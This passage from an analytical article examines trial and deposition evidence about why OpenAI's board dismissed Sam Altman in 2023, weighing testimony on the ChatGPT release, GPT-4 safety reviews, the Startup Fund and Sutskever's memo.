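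Altman's testimony in May 2026 was no more specific. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That general denial is compatible with almost any account of what he told Sutskever about McCauley. The Mendocino Voice reports that just after Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Musk's lawyer listed Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them, and asked whether he agreed.

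McCauley knows better than anyone whether she wanted Toner to leave, and her position has not changed since 2023, so she probably did not hold the view Altman attributed to her. It is less certain that he made it up. She might have said something critical about the paper, and Altman, who wanted Toner gone, might have heard it as agreement. A deliberate lie would also have been risky, because any director could expose it by speaking to McCauley, as eventually happened. But it is hard to mistake a hint for the opinion that someone should "obviously" leave, if Altman really used that word. A message that he or Sutskever wrote at the time would be better evidence than anyone's testimony years later.

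Even if Toner had committed serious misconduct by publishing her paper, Altman would still have been obliged to report McCauley's views accurately to the other directors.

### D'Angelo's part and the effect on the board

None of these accounts records what D'Angelo thought of the paper, or what he said or did in the dispute. He may have been one of the people Altman called. Besides Altman, Toner and McCauley, the directors were D'Angelo, Brockman and Sutskever, so if Altman spoke to more than one "other" board member, he spoke to at least two of those three. D'Angelo may also have been among those who questioned McCauley. WIRED asked him and Toner about Brockman's testimony in 2026, and neither responded immediately. His vote with Toner in November shows that the paper did not stop him from working with her, though he could still have thought it a mistake. Altman and Brockman had tried to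 move him off the board six months earlier, which may have made him more sympathetic to her.

The dispute over the paper more likely affected the timing of Altman's dismissal than caused it. Toner said in 2024 that matters came to a head after she published the paper (Fortune, 2024). But in her video testimony at the trial, she described a "pattern of behavior" and no single cause (Fortune, 2026), and McCauley agreed in her deposition that there were several other incidents. The outside directors already doubted what Altman told them. Most of the complaints about his treatment of executives had reached them second-hand, but they could check his statement about McCauley by asking her.

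## Documents and testimony behind the complaints about Altman's candor

McCauley's deposition comes closest to listing the complaints against Altman. In the extracts that Heath published, a lawyer asked her about six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the dismissal. Two concerned seats on the board: the stalled search for a safety expert, and the opinion about Toner that Altman allegedly attributed to McCauley. The other four were the release of ChatGPT and three episodes involving GPT-4. Her short answers are good evidence of what troubled the directors, but they do little to establish what Altman did.

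### The release of ChatGPT

The best-supported complaint is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without first telling the board. Toner learned of the release from Twitter, and she testified that she was used to the board knowing little (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

Zilis, who was still a director at the time, gave similar evidence. According to Robertson and colleagues, she testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised inside OpenAI. "Entire board" is presumably an exaggeration, since Altman was a member. She was not a neutral witness, since Musk's side called her and his lawyers represented her, and some of her answers differed from those in her deposition. But she had left the board eight months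 before the dismissal, so she had no vote to defend, and she sent Altman a friendly message after he lost his job.

Altman has a partial defence. Toner and her co-authors had pointed out that customers were already using the model behind ChatGPT, so OpenAI's staff may have seen the release as a new way of using an old product rather than something the board had to approve. That would explain why nobody asked the directors for a vote, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody told them about the release. Still, the complaint is about an omission, which is less serious than a false statement.

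### Safety reviews of GPT-4

The three GPT-4 complaints all involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release and was separate from the board of directors.

McCauley agreed that one factor in the dismissal was Altman's claim that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. In the usual account, it had approved only one. She does not say in her published answer how many it had approved, and the DSB's records would be better evidence than anyone's memory. If the usual account is right, this is the most serious of the four product complaints, because the directors were relying on the DSB to catch dangerous releases and would have had a false picture of whether it was doing so. Altman may have misunderstood how far the reviews had got, but if he was unsure, he could have said so.

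McCauley also agreed that Altman had failed to disclose the release of a GPT-4 test in India without joint review. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the release among the "red flags" that led to the dismissal. The lawyer questioning McCauley did not specify who had released the test, and either OpenAI or Microsoft could in principle have bypassed the review body they ran together. McCauley, who answered in one word, did not say when Altman learned of the test, which one would need to know to judge the charge that he kept quiet about it.

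The last complaint is that Altman falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did not need DSB review. Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that he made this claim to her (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked her whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots "to that effect".

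Sutskever also accused Altman of lying about this, but he got the story and the screenshots from Murati. She is therefore the only known source for the complaint, although several witnesses have made it. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the senior lawyer whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. Murati's evidence is still strong, because she heard the statement herself and gave her answer under oath. But Altman made the statement to an executive, and the board's public reason for dismissing him was a lack of candor with the board.

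### D'Angelo's question about the Startup Fund

Another complaint began with D'Angelo's questions about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund carrying OpenAI's name. According to Toner's deposition, founders, investors and other startup people at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured and whether it had conflicts of interest with OpenAI's investors. He then emailed the board, including Altman and perhaps a couple of other executives, to understand the structure better.

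At first the discussion was about fairness to OpenAI's investors. OpenAI was contributing to the fund, and its engineers were giving time and expertise to the fund's portfolio companies, but OpenAI's investors might not benefit. During the exchange, the directors learned that Altman was, as Toner understood it, the fund's owner. They then also became concerned that he had not told them, even though he counted as an independent director under OpenAI's financial definition.

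Altman answered this complaint at the trial. According to Lopatto and Field, he testified that he never received any money from the fund and had been its general partner, the party that controls a fund, only temporarily. He said he took the role because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving it to anyone else would have had "adverse tax consequences". Fortune reported in May 2024 that he had given up control the month before, about five months after his dismissal.

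His answer and Toner's complaint can both be true. A person can legally own a fund without taking any money out of it, and the tax explanation is plausible. But Altman addressed whether he had profited, while the directors mainly objected to having to find out about the arrangement themselves. If it was harmless, he could have explained it in a short email when it began. His claim to have no financial interest in OpenAI also needs qualification. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run.

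It is unclear how much the fund mattered to the decision. Field and Lopatto call it the primary reason for the dismissal in their summary of the trial evidence, but it is not among the six incidents that McCauley confirmed, and Toner denied that there was any single cause. The episode is clearer as evidence about D'Angelo. He put a reasonable question in writing and included Altman in the email, and the answers revealed something the directors needed to know. Toner's account of the dinner is presumably second-hand, but the emails would show whether the rest of her account is right.

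### Sutskever's 52-page memo

Sutskever set out his own complaints in a memo to the outside directors. He testified in 2025 that D'Angelo "most likely" asked him to prepare it, though he also thought that D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley might have asked together. By then he had already discussed Altman with all three. He could not remember the date or D'Angelo's exact words, only that D'Angelo had asked something like whether he had screenshots. If Sutskever is right, D'Angelo responded to serious accusations by asking for evidence, as a careful director should, and took a more active part in the dismissal than simply voting for it.

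Sutskever's 52-page memo began with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he wrote it. He had told the outside directors the same things before he sent it, and he thought Altman should be dismissed. He also sent them a similar memo about Brockman.

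Reports differ on how long Sutskever spent gathering the evidence. Reuters reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) that he gathered it for about a year, while Bloomberg reported only that he had been thinking about his concerns for that long. Bloomberg's version better fits his deposition, in which he described collecting screenshots at the directors' request. If Reuters is right, D'Angelo was asking for material that Sutskever had largely collected already.

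Most of what the public knows about the memo's contents comes from lawyers' questions in Sutskever's deposition. In the published parts, the lawyers refer to around ten of the memo's pages, often reading out just a heading or a sentence. These passages give a fair idea of Sutskever's accusations but not of how well the screenshots support them. Sutskever's lawyers kept a copy of the Brockman memo, which Musk's lawyers had not received when they questioned Sutskever.

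Some of the passages are about poor management more than lying. Sutskever criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands by Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In another section, he accused Altman of lying in a dispute involving the researcher Jakub Pachocki. Asked what the lie was, he said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. This is among Sutskever's better evidence because he knew about it first-hand. But a manager may tell two people different things to avoid an argument, without any larger plan to deceive them.

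### Murati's evidence and what nobody checked

Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. They included messages between Altman and Brockman, and her written review of Altman. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether he had checked her stories with the other people involved. He had not spoken to Brad Lightcap, a senior executive, or to Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. He said that checking had not occurred to him and that he "fully believed" what Murati told him.

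The memo's weakest claim is that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard it from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, so it had passed through at least three people before it reached D'Angelo. The published testimony includes no document that supports it.

In the memo he sent to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, Sutskever suggested that they talk to certain people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, two more OpenAI employees. He did not know whether anyone had followed this up, and he could not recall discussing it with the other directors. Two years later he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

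Murati's own experience is much better evidence than the stories she passed on. The most valuable item in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) is a document dated 30 September 2022 that lists her complaints and that she apparently shared with Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing chaos, and that the company kept changing its priorities. She also asked him to bring his concerns straight to her: "I don’t want to find out from others". She can't have written this to justify the dismissal, which was more than a year away and which nobody had yet proposed. She criticised Altman's management in the document but did not accuse him of lying.

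She went further in her sworn evidence, saying that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. But she also described her concerns as "completely management related", and Robertson and colleagues report that she thought the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Because she was one of the directors' main sources, her criticism of the process is hard to dismiss as loyalty to Altman.

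Toner thought Murati had failed to stand behind a decision she had helped bring about. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn’t realize that she was the wind." Toner had an interest in sharing the blame, but her evidence also shows that the outside directors spoke to Murati, the most important witness against Altman, themselves and did not depend on Sutskever for everything. Field and Lopatto report from Toner's testimony that the directors had not heard from Altman or Brockman, looked at either man's personnel file, or sought the views of Microsoft, other investors or customers.

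Sutskever also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience in "board matters". He was a member of that board, so he was partly criticizing himself. Inexperience is a less convincing excuse for D'Angelo, who had run a company since 2009.

### Why the directors relied on a pattern and kept it secret

The directors say they did not dismiss Altman over any single item, in response to complaints that individual items were weak. Toner told the court about a pattern of behavior that concerned his honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight. In her 2024 podcast interview, reported by Fortune, she rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board and said that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied outright. Sutskever said he had wanted to "paint a picture" from many small pieces of evidence.

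This is a reasonable way for a board to think. A board can dismiss a chief executive simply because it no longer trusts him, without the proof of a particular lie that a court might need. Directors who don't work at a company learn most of what they know about it from the chief executive, and they can't supervise him if they have to verify everything he tells them. McCauley similarly testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to function. She also said that employees had begun to copy him, creating "a culture of lying".

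A large number of incidents is persuasive only if the evidence for them comes from different sources. Much of the memo came from Murati, so its 52 pages are closer to one person's well-documented testimony than to dozens of separate confirmations. The directors had fewer examples from their own experience, but these did not depend on Murati. They knew firsthand that they had missed the release of ChatGPT, that Altman had not mentioned his position in the Startup Fund, and that McCauley denied the opinion he had allegedly attributed to her. Without the memo, they would still have had a case for distrusting him, though perhaps not for dismissing him without a hearing.

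Sutskever said he left Altman out because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. The fear was understandable, since Altman had already proposed removing D'Angelo and was pressing for Toner's removal, and the four directors needed all four of their votes. But secrecy also kept them from questioning the people who could have confirmed or corrected the memo. As a compromise, the directors could have suspended Altman and had outside lawyers investigate before making a final decision. This would have needed the same four votes and carried many of the same risks, but it would have given Altman a chance to reply.

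Field reports that D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever signed a document on 16 November 2023 that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The signatures suggest that they acted by written consent, which the 2016 bylaws allowed, and had made the decision before the announcement on 17 November. Altman testified that they told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and that they refused to explain further.

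### What the WilmerHale review concluded

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. It concluded that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

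Both sides can find support in these conclusions. The summary confirms that the directors gave their real reasons, but not that Altman misled them. Conduct that does not require a dismissal may still justify one. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

WilmerHale concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This is hard to reconcile with later testimony, because three of the six incidents McCauley confirmed involved safety reviews. Most likely, the directors objected to what Altman told people about the reviews and did not think that a particular product was dangerous. The full report might settle this, but OpenAI released only the summary, which covers none of the individual complaints. Zilis testified that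 the firm had not told the public what really happened, and that this worried her more than anything else about the aftermath. She had her own loyalties, but the criticism is fair, because readers have to accept the conclusions without seeing the evidence, and Altman ran the company that chose what to publish.

Taylor's committee had seen more, and it recommended keeping Altman and Brockman. "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders," Taylor said. The board then was Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. If Taylor was speaking for all three, D'Angelo had either changed his mind about Altman or decided that OpenAI was better off with him despite the earlier complaints.

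### Altman's answers in court

In May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began cross-examining Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." Ortutay and O'Brien report that he disagreed with the testimony portraying him as dishonest.

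Molo's broad questions about Altman's character did little to establish what happened in 2022 and 2023. Questions about the DSB's approvals, the test in India or Kwon's advice would have been harder to answer in general terms. In the main accounts of his testimony, Altman does not address those three complaints individually, and his most specific reply is his explanation of the Startup Fund.
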